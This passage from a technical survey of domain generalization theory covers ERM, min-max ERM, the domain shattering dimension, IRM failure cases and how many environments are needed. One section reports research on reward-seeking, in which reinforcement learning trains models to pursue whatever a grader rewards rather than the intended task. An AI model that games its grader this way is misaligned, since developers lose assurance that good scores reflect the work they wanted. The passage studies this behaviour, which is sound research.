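ERM minimises average error across environments, so it can pick the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which one rule has an error of 0.3 in every environment, while another has no error in half of the environments and an error of 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second rule because its average error is lower, at 0.25, even though it is no better than guessing in half of the environments.

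Their learner, min-max ERM, instead picks the rule whose worst error across the training environments is smallest:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h}\ \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}}\ \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_e(h),$$

where the hat on $\mathrm{err}$ marks an estimate from data. In the example it picks the second rule only if all the sampled environments come from the half where that rule is perfect. With seven environments the chance of this is 1 in 128. ERM picks the second rule whenever fewer than 60% of the sampled environments come from the bad half. That happens 77% of the time with seven environments and 97% of the time with 100, so extra environments make ERM more likely to choose badly.

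Min-max ERM, which minimises the worst error across the training environments, does not protect against a shortcut that works in all of them. In Coloured MNIST, the colour rule is wrong 20% and 10% of the time in the two training environments, while the shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in both, so min-max ERM picks colour.

All this requires accurate error estimates. For min-max ERM, on the order of $(d_{VC} + \ln(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ samples per environment keep every estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true error with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension of the class and $n$ is the number of environments. The dependence on $n$ comes from a union bound over environments. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) uses the same step for predictors that may return several labels.

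### The domain shattering dimension

For a finite list of $M$ rules, the formula $\ln(M/\delta)/\gamma$ from the previous section applies with "has a low error" in place of "is invariant". It is simpler to use in this case because one environment is enough to check whether a rule's error is low.

For infinite classes, Dwork and colleagues replace $\ln M$ with a new measure. A set $S$ of environments is shattered if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, the class contains a rule $h_E$ with

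$$\mathrm{err}_e(h_E) < \tau-\alpha \ \text{ for } e \in E, \qquad \mathrm{err}_e(h_E) > \tau \ \text{ for } e \in S\setminus E.$$

The domain shattering dimension, $d_{\text{dom}}$, is the size of the largest shattered set.

For a small example, suppose a blood test returns a whole number from 0 to 4 and each rule diagnoses a disease when the reading reaches some threshold. At hospital A, 40% of patients have a reading of 2 and are ill, and the rest have a reading of 0 and are healthy. At hospital B, 20% have a reading of 1 and are ill, 20% have a reading of 3 and are healthy, and the rest have a reading of 0 and are healthy. The four thresholds have these error rates:

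| Diagnose if the reading is at least | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |

With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, an error counts as low if it is under 25% and high if it is over 30%. The four rows contain all four combinations of low and high, so the rules shatter the two hospitals and the dimension is at least 2.

When a class of rules shatters a large set of environments, a learner can't infer from a rule's success in some of them that it will succeed in the others. If the class shatters 20 hospitals and the learner has data from ten, the data fit both a rule that does well at all 20 and a rule that does well only at those ten.

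The dimension is small when environments resemble each other. Suppose hospitals fall into ten types, and any rule's error differs by at most $\alpha$ between two hospitals of the same type. A rule with an error below $\tau-\alpha$ at one hospital then has an error below $\tau$ at every other hospital of that type, so a shattered set can't contain two hospitals of the same type. The dimension is therefore at most ten, however many hospitals there are and however complicated the rules. If all hospitals are of one type, a single hospital is enough.

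Hospitals that differ only in their mix of patients can be of one type in this sense. If the right diagnosis for each kind of patient is the same everywhere, and no kind is more than 10% more common at one hospital than at another, a rule that is wrong for 25% of patients at one hospital is wrong for at most 27.5% at any other.

An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, allows a different threshold for each environment instead of a single $\tau$. Dwork and colleagues show that this can overstate the number of environments required. If every rule in the class has an error below 0.3 in every environment, a learner that aims for 0.3 needs no data, and the domain shattering dimension at $\tau = 0.3$ is zero. The errors may still vary in complicated ways around some lower threshold, which can raise the fat-shattering dimension.

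### The upper bound and where Chernoff enters

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new environments in which min-max ERM's rule exceeds the error $\tau$ is at most

$$C\,\frac{d_{\text{dom}}\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for some constant $C$ that they don't specify. To allow for estimates that are off by up to $\varepsilon$, the good rule's error has to be at most $\tau-\alpha-2\varepsilon$. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of environments is then $d_{\text{dom}}/\gamma$.

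The proof resembles the VC argument in the previous section, but the margin complicates it. Say that a rule passes in an environment if its error there is below $\tau-\alpha$, fails if its error is above $\tau$, and does neither in between. The min-max rule passes in every training environment because its worst estimated error is no higher than the good rule's. The rest of the proof must show that a bad rule, one that fails in more than a share $\gamma$ of all environments, is unlikely to pass in all $n$ training environments.

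1. As before, imagine a second sample of $n$ environments, a "ghost" sample that nobody collects. By the multiplicative Chernoff bound, a fixed bad rule fails in more than $\gamma n/2$ of them with probability at least one half, provided that $n$ is at least about $5.6/\gamma$. So the chance that some bad rule passes the whole first sample is at most twice the chance that some rule passes it and fails this often in the second.

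2. Pool the $2n$ environments and split them at random. Such a rule fails in more than a share $\gamma/4$ of the pool, so the chance that the first half avoids all its failures is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^n$.

3. Apply the union bound over the different patterns of passes and fails that the rules can produce on the $2n$ environments. If there are $N$ patterns, then

$$\Pr[\text{some bad rule passes all } n] \ \le\ 2N\Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{4}\Big)^n.$$

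The result has the same form as $m(1-p)^n$, the bound for $m$ spurious features with revealing probability $p$. The exponential decay comes from the random split. The proof uses the Chernoff bound only to show that an event has probability one half.

Hoeffding's inequality would again be wasteful for rare failures. At $\gamma = 1\%$ the first step would need about 14,000 environments instead of 560.

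If every rule either passed or failed in each environment, the number of patterns would grow like $n^{d_{\text{dom}}}$, but the standard argument for this fails when some cases are undecided. Dwork and colleagues use a 2022 result by Alon and colleagues to fill in the undecided cases, leaving at most $(2n)^{C'd_{\text{dom}}\log(2n)}$ patterns for some constant $C'$. The logarithm of this number contains $\log^2(2n)$, which is why the bound has a squared logarithm.

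The learner uses neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$, so a range of guarantees applies to the same trained rule. If the good rule's error stays fixed while $\tau$ and $\alpha$ rise together, the dimension cannot increase, and the bound covers a larger share of environments at a more lenient error level.

### What no learner can avoid

The lower bound for all learners is

$$\gamma \ \ge\ c\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{d_{\text{dom}} + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big\}$$

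for some constant $c$. It matches the upper bound except for constants and the factor $\log^2 n$, which is not negligible. If both constants were 1, then for a dimension of 10, 1,000 environments and $\delta = 0.01$ the upper bound would be 48% and the lower bound 1.5%.

The hard case is a version of the binomial model. Most environments, a share of $1-4\gamma$, are identical, and every rule is always right in them. The remaining share of $4\gamma$ is spread evenly over $d_{\text{dom}}$ rare environments that the class shatters. Each rare environment comes in one of two versions, chosen by a coin toss before training, and no rule does well in both. The learner must guess the version of any rare environment it has not seen, and is wrong half the time.

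The learner has to see about half of the rare environments to keep its share of failures down to $\gamma$. Each draw is a rare one with probability $4\gamma$, so this is a search for $k = d_{\text{dom}}/2$ revealing environments with $p = 4\gamma$. The proof shows that $n$ has to be at least $d_{\text{dom}}/(16\gamma)$, which is 125 environments for a dimension of 100 and a tolerance of 5%.

The result requires a failure probability below 1/4 and $\tau$ of at most 1/2. Dwork and colleagues also add the common environment and the second versions of the rare ones to the original family, which doesn't change its dimension. Without some addition like this, the claim would be false. If every environment had its own separate set of inputs, a learner that knew the family could work out the best rule for each set in advance and would need no training environments.

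The lower bound applies to learners with a target error slightly below $\tau$. For $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, it covers learners with a target below 26.3%, while the upper bound is for a learner with a target of 30%. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether this gap can be closed.

### Comparison with the VC dimension

The domain shattering dimension is generally hard to compute, as the VC dimension is. It does have a ceiling in terms of the VC dimension, however:

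$$d_{\text{dom}} = O\big(d_{VC}\log(1/\alpha)\big)$$

for any family of environments and any $\alpha$ below one half. A class that is learnable in a single environment is therefore also learnable across environments, if it contains a rule that is good everywhere.

The proof uses the Chernoff and union bounds again, this time on data points. If a class shatters $k$ environments, it contains $2^k$ rules such that any two differ in error by more than $\alpha$ in at least one of the environments. On the order of $k/\alpha^2$ data points from each environment can represent the errors of all these rules to within $\alpha/2$. This makes about $k^2/\alpha^2$ points in total, and any two of the rules must disagree on at least one of them. But a class of VC dimension $d_{VC}$ can label $N$ points in only about $N^{d_{VC}}$ ways. So $2^k$ can't exceed roughly $(k^2/\alpha^2)^{d_{VC}}$, which limits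 $k$ to the order of $d_{VC}\log(1/\alpha)$.

Some classes reach this ceiling. The threshold rules in the blood-test example have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can classify a low reading as ill and a higher one as healthy, but they shatter two hospitals. Dwork and colleagues construct families in which threshold rules shatter at least four environments for a margin of 1% and at least seven for a margin of 0.1%. Combining $d$ separate copies of the thresholds multiplies both the VC dimension and the number of shattered environments by $d$.

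Linear rules on 100 inputs have a VC dimension of 101. For a fixed margin and tolerance, the upper bound on the number of environments needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues' general-position theorem for IRM depends on the number of inputs in a similar way, although it concerns a different goal. For the goal considered here, far fewer environments can be enough if they are alike.

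### If no rule is good everywhere

In other problems, the relation between input and label varies so much that no rule does well in all environments. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proves a lower bound for such problems. It measures excess error, the learner's average error over all environments minus that of the best possible rule.

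In their hard case, all environments share the same $s$ inputs. Each input has an underlying label, and every environment has its own noisy copy of it. The margin $h$, between 0 and 1, limits the noise: the more common label of an input occurs in at least a share $(1+h)/2$ of environments. The learner may know each training environment completely. Still, for the worst meta-distribution, the excess error of the best learner is at least

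$$c\,\min\left(\frac{s-1}{nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{s-1}{n}}\right),$$

provided that $n \ge V \ge s$, where $V$ is the VC dimension of the class and $c$ is a constant.

If there is no margin ($h = 0$), the second term applies, and reaching an excess error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(s-1)/\varepsilon^2$ environments. Halving the excess error therefore takes four times as many. With a fixed margin and a small $\varepsilon$, it takes on the order of $(s-1)/(h\varepsilon)$ environments, so halving the excess error takes twice as many.

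Each environment supplies only one random draw of each input's label, however many samples it contains. If an input has label 1 in 55% of environments, it takes about 540 environments to establish with 99% confidence that 1 is the more common label. Choosing the wrong label also adds little error, because that label is still correct in 45% of environments.

This is consistent with the $1/\gamma$ in Dwork and colleagues' bound. They assume that some rule has low error in every environment, so a single failure is evidence against a rule. In Wang and colleagues' hard case, even the best rule is often wrong, so the learner has to compare how often each rule is wrong. The two bounds also measure error differently, since $\gamma$ is a share of environments and $\varepsilon$ is an average error rate.

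Wang and colleagues use their theorem to explain why specialised methods have done no better than ERM or guessing on common benchmarks, including Coloured MNIST with its two training environments. They also found that accuracy generally rose as they added environments. But a lower bound for the worst meta-distribution doesn't show that a method will fail on a particular problem. Two environments were enough for IRM on Coloured MNIST, which, unlike the worst case, has a feature whose relation to the label is perfectly stable.

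### Choosing the share first

Dwork and colleagues fix an acceptable error and limit the share of environments that exceed it. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, do the reverse. They fix the share of environments that the predictor has to serve and look for the lowest risk $t$ that it can promise there:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_e\big[R^e(f) \le t\big] \ge 1-\gamma.$$

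(They write $\alpha$ for the share $1-\gamma$, which is unrelated to the margin above.) A share of one half gives the median environment, and a share of 1 gives the worst case, ignoring environments with probability zero.

In the two-rule example, this choice determines which rule is preferred. At a share of 50%, the second rule has a guaranteed error of 0, compared with 0.3 for the first, so the second is preferred. At any higher share, the second rule's guaranteed error rises to 0.5 while the first's stays at 0.3, so the first is preferred.

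In practice the learner has only the risks from its training environments. Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to these risks, which lets the estimated risks extend beyond the worst one in training, and minimise the curve's quantile. If the curve is a normal distribution, the method minimises the mean risk plus $z$ times the standard deviation across environments, where $z$ grows with the chosen share. A share close to 1 therefore penalises any difference in risk between environments, which brings the method close to invariance. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under further conditions on a linear causal model, the method recovers the true causal weights in the limit.

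In Coloured MNIST, for example, the colour rule's training errors of 20% and 10% have a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The shape rule's errors have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of zero. The shape rule wins when $z$ exceeds 1.41, which corresponds to a share of 92%.

Eastwood and colleagues trained neural networks on this problem. Their method reached a test accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 69.7% for IRM and 27.9% for ERM. Both their method and IRM started from an ERM solution. GroupDRO, a group-based min-max method, reached only 29.0%, as expected from its reliance on colour. Eastwood and colleagues tried values of the share between $1-e^{-100}$ and $1-e^{-1000}$ and chose among them with data from the test environment. These values can't be taken literally, because two training environments can't justify a claim about all but one in $e^{100}$ new ones.

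Their bound on the number of environments makes the same point. The chance that the promised share is too high by more than $\varepsilon$, apart from a bias due to smoothing, is at most about

$$8N e^{-n\varepsilon^2/64},$$

where $N$ measures the variety of risk curves that the predictors can produce. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a failure probability of 1%, this takes about 171,000 environments even if $N$ is 1. Much of that is slack in the proof. For a single predictor chosen in advance, the standard inequality for estimated distributions gives 1,060.

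If a single rule succeeds in all of 90 environments, we can conclude with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 5% of environments. Even 1,060 environments is far more than this, because estimating a quantile, as in Wang and colleagues' problem, requires measuring a frequency rather than only ruling out frequent failures. The number of environments needed to estimate a quantile therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

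Eastwood and colleagues aim for low loss in a chosen share of environments. They accept that interpreting this share precisely requires many training environments, but they report good results with few. They trained a model on photographs from 243 wildlife cameras, with the share set to 90%, and tested it on 48 other cameras. Its loss was below 1.81 on 90% of the test cameras, compared with 2.73 for ERM and 2.36 for IRM. They caution that the test cameras may not be random draws from the same population.

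### If an adversary picks the order

All these guarantees need random draws. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without them. In its model, each input has the same correct label in every environment, and environments differ only in which inputs they contain. The learner sees every label in a growing region of an infinite input space and must find the rule that is correct on the whole space.

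Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and there are three candidate rules: one labels every number as 0, one labels only even numbers as 1, and one labels only multiples of four as 1. If the training region contains only odd numbers, all three rules label every training example as 0, so the learner cannot distinguish between them however many examples it sees.

They prove that this can happen for any class with more than two rules. For every number $M$, there is an order of the inputs in which no learner can be sure of finding the correct rule after $M$ steps. In the proof, each label is 0 or 1, so on each input, at least two of any three rules agree. Three rules form only three pairs, so with infinitely many inputs, some pair must agree on infinitely many of them. An adversary can show the learner as many of these inputs as it likes before showing one where the pair differs.

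Tolerating a small error does not help. If the test distribution gives every input some probability, an adversary can still delay showing the inputs that distinguish the rules, and the error on those inputs doesn't shrink until they appear. Random training inputs don't help either if the training distribution leaves out the inputs that matter, but a finite sample is enough if that distribution gives every input some probability and the class is finite. Dwork and colleagues get the same protection by assuming that new environments come from the same meta-distribution as the training ones.

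A known order can also make the number finite. Yang and colleagues cite a result about rules that a finite automaton (a simple machine with $q$ internal states) can compute on strings of symbols. If the learner sees all strings in order of length, the strings of up to $2q-2$ symbols determine the rule. This bound holds only for that order.

### One shortcut under several goals

The table sets these results beside the threshold for IRM.

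| Result | Goal | Main assumption | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear Gaussian model | Use no spurious feature | Linear features, environments in general position | $d_e+1$, or $d_e+2$ with unequal variances |
| Dwork and colleagues | Error at most $\tau$ in all but a share $\gamma$ of new environments | One rule is good everywhere; random draws | About $d_{\text{dom}}/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors |
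| Wang and colleagues | Average error within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule's | Random draws from the worst meta-distribution | At least of order $(s-1)/\varepsilon^2$, or $(s-1)/(h\varepsilon)$ with a fixed margin |
| Eastwood and colleagues | Lowest risk that holds in a chosen share of environments | Random draws; limited variety of risk curves | Of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the share |
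| Yang and colleagues | The correct rule on every input | An adversary picks the order | No number works for every order |

These goals can favour different rules on the same data. Suppose a rule based on a marking on X-rays gives the wrong diagnosis 10% of the time in 99% of hospitals and 90% of the time in the other 1%. Another rule, based on real signs of disease, is wrong 25% of the time in every hospital.

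The marking, with an average error of 10.8%, is the better choice for a team that wants the lowest average error or the lowest error in 95% of hospitals. Either rule is acceptable to a team that allows errors above 30% in up to 5% of hospitals. Only a team that tolerates failure in fewer than 1% of hospitals has to avoid the marking. The training data for min-max ERM must then include at least one of the unusual hospitals, and a 99% chance of that requires 459 training hospitals, the number that the binomial model gave for $p = 0.01$.

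## When do more environments not help?

The requirement of 459 hospitals is based on the assumptions that the hospitals are independent draws, that the next hospital will come from the same population, and that the training method will drop the shortcut once an unusual hospital exposes it. If any of these assumptions fails, adding more environments can bring little or no benefit.

### Hospitals that copy each other

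Suppose a team has X-rays from 100 hospitals, and one hospital in ten would expose a spurious marking. If the hospitals are independent, the chance that none exposes it is $0.9^{100}$, about 0.003%. But if the hospitals belong to ten chains, and those in the same chain are identical as environments because they use the same scanners and routines, the team has only ten independent draws. The chance that none exposes the marking is then $0.9^{10}$, about 35%.

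The expected number of revealing hospitals is ten in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. The Chernoff bound does not distinguish them either, because it assumes that the hospitals are independent.

Most chains are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each hospital follows its chain's practice with probability $c$ and otherwise behaves like a fresh draw from the population. A chain of ten hospitals then misses the marking with probability

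$$0.9\,\big(c + 0.9(1-c)\big)^{10} + 0.1\,\big(0.9(1-c)\big)^{10},$$

and the tenth power of this is the chance that all ten chains miss it.

| Chance $c$ of following the chain | Chance that 100 hospitals miss the marking | Equivalent number of independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 59 |
| 0.8 | 4.6% | 29 |
| 1 | 35% | 10 |

Using several revealing hospitals to guard against coding errors doesn't help if the hospitals are copies of one another. If ten hospitals belong to the same chain, a chain-wide coding error appears in all ten.

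The safe remedy is to count chains instead of hospitals. At $p = 0.1$, a team needs 44 chains for a 99% chance of exposing the marking. The team should also keep each chain together when it sets hospitals aside for validation. Otherwise it will validate the model on copies of the training hospitals.

Some kinds of dependence help. Suppose 20 of a region's 200 hospitals are revealing. A team that picks 44 different hospitals at random misses all 20 with probability 0.5%, compared with 1% if it draws independently and can pick the same hospital twice.

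### A feature that never varies

Suppose every hospital in a country X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which leaves a mark on the image. If the mark occurs with pneumonia at the same rate in all of these hospitals, its revealing probability in that country is zero. The mark then satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM will use it if it improves the predictions.

If a mark on the images has the same relation to the disease in every training hospital, no method can tell from those images that the mark is spurious. The images would be the same if the relation could never fail, so any algorithm would return the same model in both cases. If the relation holds in all of 300 hospitals, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of hospitals. That bound applies to hospitals in this country, but not to a hospital abroad that uses portable machines for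 every patient.

The team has to create the missing variation. It could edit the mark out of some images, or X-ray a random selection of patients with the portable machine, regardless of how ill they are. One hospital that did this would teach the team more about the mark than any number of ordinary hospitals.

In reinforcement learning, more variety could even make an unwanted strategy more likely. A model tries out actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. Each environment is a task together with the rule that grades it. The tasks may differ in every other way, but a high grade always counts as success. A reward-seeker is a model that works out what the grader rewards and acts on that. This strategy can succeed in every training environment, whether or not the grader rewards what the developers intended.

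*Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A possible reason is that with 100 equally frequent tasks, a trick that works on only one of them can be rewarded in at most 1% of the training, while a strategy that works on all of them can be rewarded throughout.

The post's equations divide an AI model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't. Each type has its own level of skill, which grows with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. If reward-seeking starts with a skill advantage and carries over at least as well as task-specific habits, it takes over once there are enough different environments, even if it is rare at first.

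The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that learning to do a task directly never helps with the reward-seeking route. One reader objected that reasoning about reward may have a disadvantage that the model leaves out, and that arithmetic also carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking, so variety should favour useful general skills too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

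Evidence that this kind of training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of a training run and taught each version what its grader supposedly rewarded. Later versions were more inclined to act accordingly. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Both tests compare stages of training rather than training runs with more and fewer environments, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

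### When the next hospital comes from a different population

The guarantees for the next environment assume that it comes from the same meta-distribution as the training environments. They can survive a limited change. Let $Q$ be the distribution of training environments and $P$ that of test environments, and suppose there is a number $B$ such that

$$P(S) \le B\,Q(S) \quad\text{for every set } S \text{ of environments}.$$

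If no group of environments is more than $B$ times as common at test as in training, then a rule that fails in at most a fraction $\gamma$ of training environments fails in at most a fraction $B\gamma$ of test environments.

For example, suppose 10% of the hospitals in the training population are rural, and a team wants to use its model only in those. Then $B = 10$. A rule that fails in 5% of all hospitals could fail in 50% of the rural ones, if all the failures are rural. To guarantee that a rule fails in at most 5% of the rural hospitals, the team has to aim for a failure rate of 0.5% across the training population, which takes about ten times as many environments. For the million candidate rules considered earlier, the number rises from 370 to 3,694. If the team sampled only rural hospitals, $B$ would be 1 and 370 environments would be enough.

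If the training population has no rural hospitals, no such $B$ exists, and a rule that works in every urban hospital could still fail in every rural one. If a share $s$ of the test hospitals are of a kind missing from training, and the bound holds for the rest, the rule fails in at most a share $B\gamma + s$ of all test hospitals.

IRM is meant for cases like this, where test environments may be unlike anything in training. The general-position theorem for linear regression doesn't need a $B$, because it assumes a relation with the same form everywhere. If an outcome rises by 2 for each unit of a stable feature, data with feature values between 0 and 1 are enough to predict the outcome at 100.

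Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) show in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that linear classification needs much stronger restrictions than linear regression on how environments may differ, because a yes-or-no label carries less information than a numerical one. The restrictions concern the support of each distribution, the region where it has positive probability.

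Suppose diagnosis depends on one blood value. At every training hospital, patients with a value below 1 are healthy, patients with a value above 2 are ill, and no patient has a value in between. The true cutoff could be 1.2 or 1.8. At a new hospital where all values lie between 1.2 and 1.8, these two cutoffs give opposite diagnoses for every patient. Any rule will therefore be wrong for at least half of these patients under one of the two cutoffs. Adding more training hospitals of the same kind does not help determine which cutoff is correct.

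Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee good performance in all environments if the stable features can take values at test time that never occurred in training.

IRM can fail in a new environment even when the stable features take only values seen in training, as another of their examples shows. A stable feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label always equals it. A spurious feature, also 0 or 1, agrees with the stable one more than half the time, at a rate that varies between environments. Consider a classifier that adds the stable feature to half the spurious one and predicts 1 if the total is at least 0.75. It is right for all four combinations of the two features, so its error is zero in every training environment, even if there are infinitely many. If the loss counts mistakes, this classifier satisfies the IRM constraint, just as the correct rule does.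 In a new environment where the spurious feature equals 10, the classifier predicts 1 whatever the stable feature is.

Varying how often the spurious feature agrees with the label across environments doesn't help when the label depends only on the stable feature. Once the model has the stable feature, the spurious one adds no information about the label, so changes in that agreement never make the classifier worse. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets with human labels are like this, since people label a photograph of a cow by looking at the cow.

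Their remedy is to add an information bottleneck, a limit on how much information the representation may carry. In the example, a score that uses only the stable feature has two possible values and carries one bit. A score that also uses the spurious feature has four possible values and carries about 1.47 bits if the two features agree 90% of the time. A tight enough limit therefore excludes the spurious feature. They prove that invariance and the bottleneck together can be enough when the stable features take no new values at test, even if the spurious ones do. The blood-test example can still be solved only with data from the gap.

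### When the simplified constraint accepts the wrong predictor

In the two-input version of Coloured MNIST, two environments determine everything that IRM can learn about invariance, but Kamath and colleagues found a case where the practical form of IRM still picks a predictor that isn't invariant. In their example, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape is therefore the better predictor in both, unlike in the original problem.

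One can find the mistake by hand. Write the prediction as $a$ times the shape plus $b$ times the colour, and let $c_e$ be the average of colour times label in environment $e$. This average is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.5 in the second. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment exactly when

$$a^2 + b^2 + 1.6\,ab\,c_e \;=\; 0.8\,a + b\,c_e .$$

Each side is a straight line in $c_e$. Two straight lines that agree at two points are the same line, so two environments are enough to force

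$$a^2 + b^2 = 0.8\,a \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.6\,ab = b .$$

The second equation holds if $b = 0$, and then the first gives $a = 0$, which is the predictor that always outputs zero, or $a = 0.8$, which is the correct shape rule. But the second equation also holds if $a = 0.625$, and then the first gives $b = \pm 0.331$. These two predictors use the colour but have zero penalty in every environment of the family, so adding more environments from the family cannot rule them out.

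IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight picks whichever of these predictors has the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues give these losses, where each column shows how often the colour disagrees with the label:

| Predictor | 20% (training) | 25% (training) | 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
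| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Practical IRM does worse than ERM in the test environment. Raising the penalty weight widens the gap, because the weight on colour rises from about 0.25 in the ERM solution to 0.33.

Adding any number of training environments in which the colour disagrees less than 28% of the time leaves the choice unchanged. The shape rule has the lowest training loss only if the average rate of disagreement is between about 29% and 71%. A single extra environment with a rate of 50% would achieve this by raising the average to 32%. This would work by making the colour less useful on average, since the wrong predictors would still have zero penalty.

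All the predictors in the table except the zero one make the same yes-or-no decisions, because the shape always determines the sign. They are right 90% of the time even in the test environment. They differ only in confidence, so the failure matters to someone who uses the predicted probabilities but does not change the error rate.

The extra solutions also exist only when the stable feature is fairly reliable. If $s$ is the average of shape times label, the same algebra gives $b^2 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4s^2}$, which is positive only when the shape disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time. In the original Coloured MNIST, they disagree 25% of the time, so IRMv1 does not have this problem there.

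When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the new rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but wasn't clearly worse. The failure was more apparent with a network that processed the digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-input problem.

Enforcing the full constraint fixes this, because it compares the average label across environments for each value of the prediction. When the shape is $+1$ and the colour is $-1$, the wrong predictor outputs 0.29. The average label for these inputs is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second, so the full constraint rules out this predictor after two environments. The adversarial method of Gu and colleagues enforces a similar constraint for variables that a team can measure separately.

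Even with the full invariance constraint, IRM doesn't always pick the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss. Kamath and colleagues constructed a family of environments in which one invariant predictor's loss ranges from 0.455 to almost 0.5, while another's is 0.47 in every environment. If the first predictor has the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM picks it, although its worst-case loss is higher. Adding more environments in which the first predictor has the lower loss doesn't change the choice.

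### Nonlinear representations

In the linear Gaussian model, each new environment removes one dimension of misleading combinations until none is left. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning fails when the representation can be any function. Theorem 6.1 keeps the Gaussian features but lets the input mix them in any way that loses no information. For any number of training environments, they construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere.

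The construction relies on a fact about high dimensions. If the $d_e$ spurious features each have variance 1, nearly all of an environment's data lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from their mean. So draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\, d_e}$, with $\epsilon$ somewhat above 1, around the spurious mean of each class in each training environment. The share of the training data outside these balls is at most

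$$u = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With 100 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about four in a million.

Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the stable features. Outside them it outputs all the features, and the classifier gives them the same weights as ERM would. The resulting predictor has these properties:

- It agrees with the optimal invariant predictor on all but a share $u$ of the training data.
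- Its IRM penalty is at most of order $u^2$, times a factor that grows with $d_e$ and the average squared length of the spurious means.
- Suppose a new environment's spurious mean is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon + r)\sqrt{d_e}$ from the centre of every ball. With $n$ training environments, the predictor then agrees with ERM on all but a share $\frac{2n}{\sqrt{\pi}\,r}e^{-r^2}$ of the new data.
- If ERM's weights on the spurious features work reasonably well in every training environment, and the new mean points far enough in the opposite direction, the predictor is wrong more than 97.5% of the time, minus that same small share.

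The predictor can also score better than the stable rule on the penalised objective. It uses more information than the stable rule on the few training points outside the balls, which lowers the risk by an amount roughly proportional to $u$, while the penalty is proportional to $u^2$. For a fixed penalty weight and enough spurious dimensions, the reduction in risk can exceed the penalty.

More environments add more balls, but in high dimensions the balls fill almost none of the space. Suppose there are 100 spurious dimensions, and each coordinate of the spurious means is an independent normal draw with standard deviation 2. For $\epsilon = 2$, a standard bound on the chi-squared distribution shows that a data point from a new environment lands in any given ball with probability below $2 \times 10^{-16}$. Covering 1% of new data would therefore take more than ten trillion training environments.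 The linear theorem requires 101 or 102 environments for the same number of dimensions.

### What the nonlinear theorem implies for trained networks

Theorem 6.1 proves that a bad predictor exists, but not that training finds it. Rosenfeld and colleagues build this predictor from the spurious means, which a network would have to learn from the raw inputs. The network would also have to switch to different features at the edge of each ball, although almost no training data lie beyond it. With 50,000 training images and the numbers above, there would most likely be no image outside the balls, so the bad predictor and the stable rule would have identical losses and penalties on the training data. The network's architecture and training procedure, which the theorem doesn't model, would then determine which of the two it resembles outside the balls.

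The theorem's argument isn't specific to IRM, because any method that judges predictors only by their behaviour on the training data will miss a difference that appears only elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several other objectives that penalise differences between environments. They conclude that IRM brings no real improvement over ERM in this setting. This conclusion concerns guarantees, so a particular network trained with IRM could still do better than one trained with ERM.

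Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can encode which region belongs to which environment. In Coloured MNIST, every combination of shape and colour occurs in both training environments and at test, so there is no separate region where a predictor could switch to using colour undetected.

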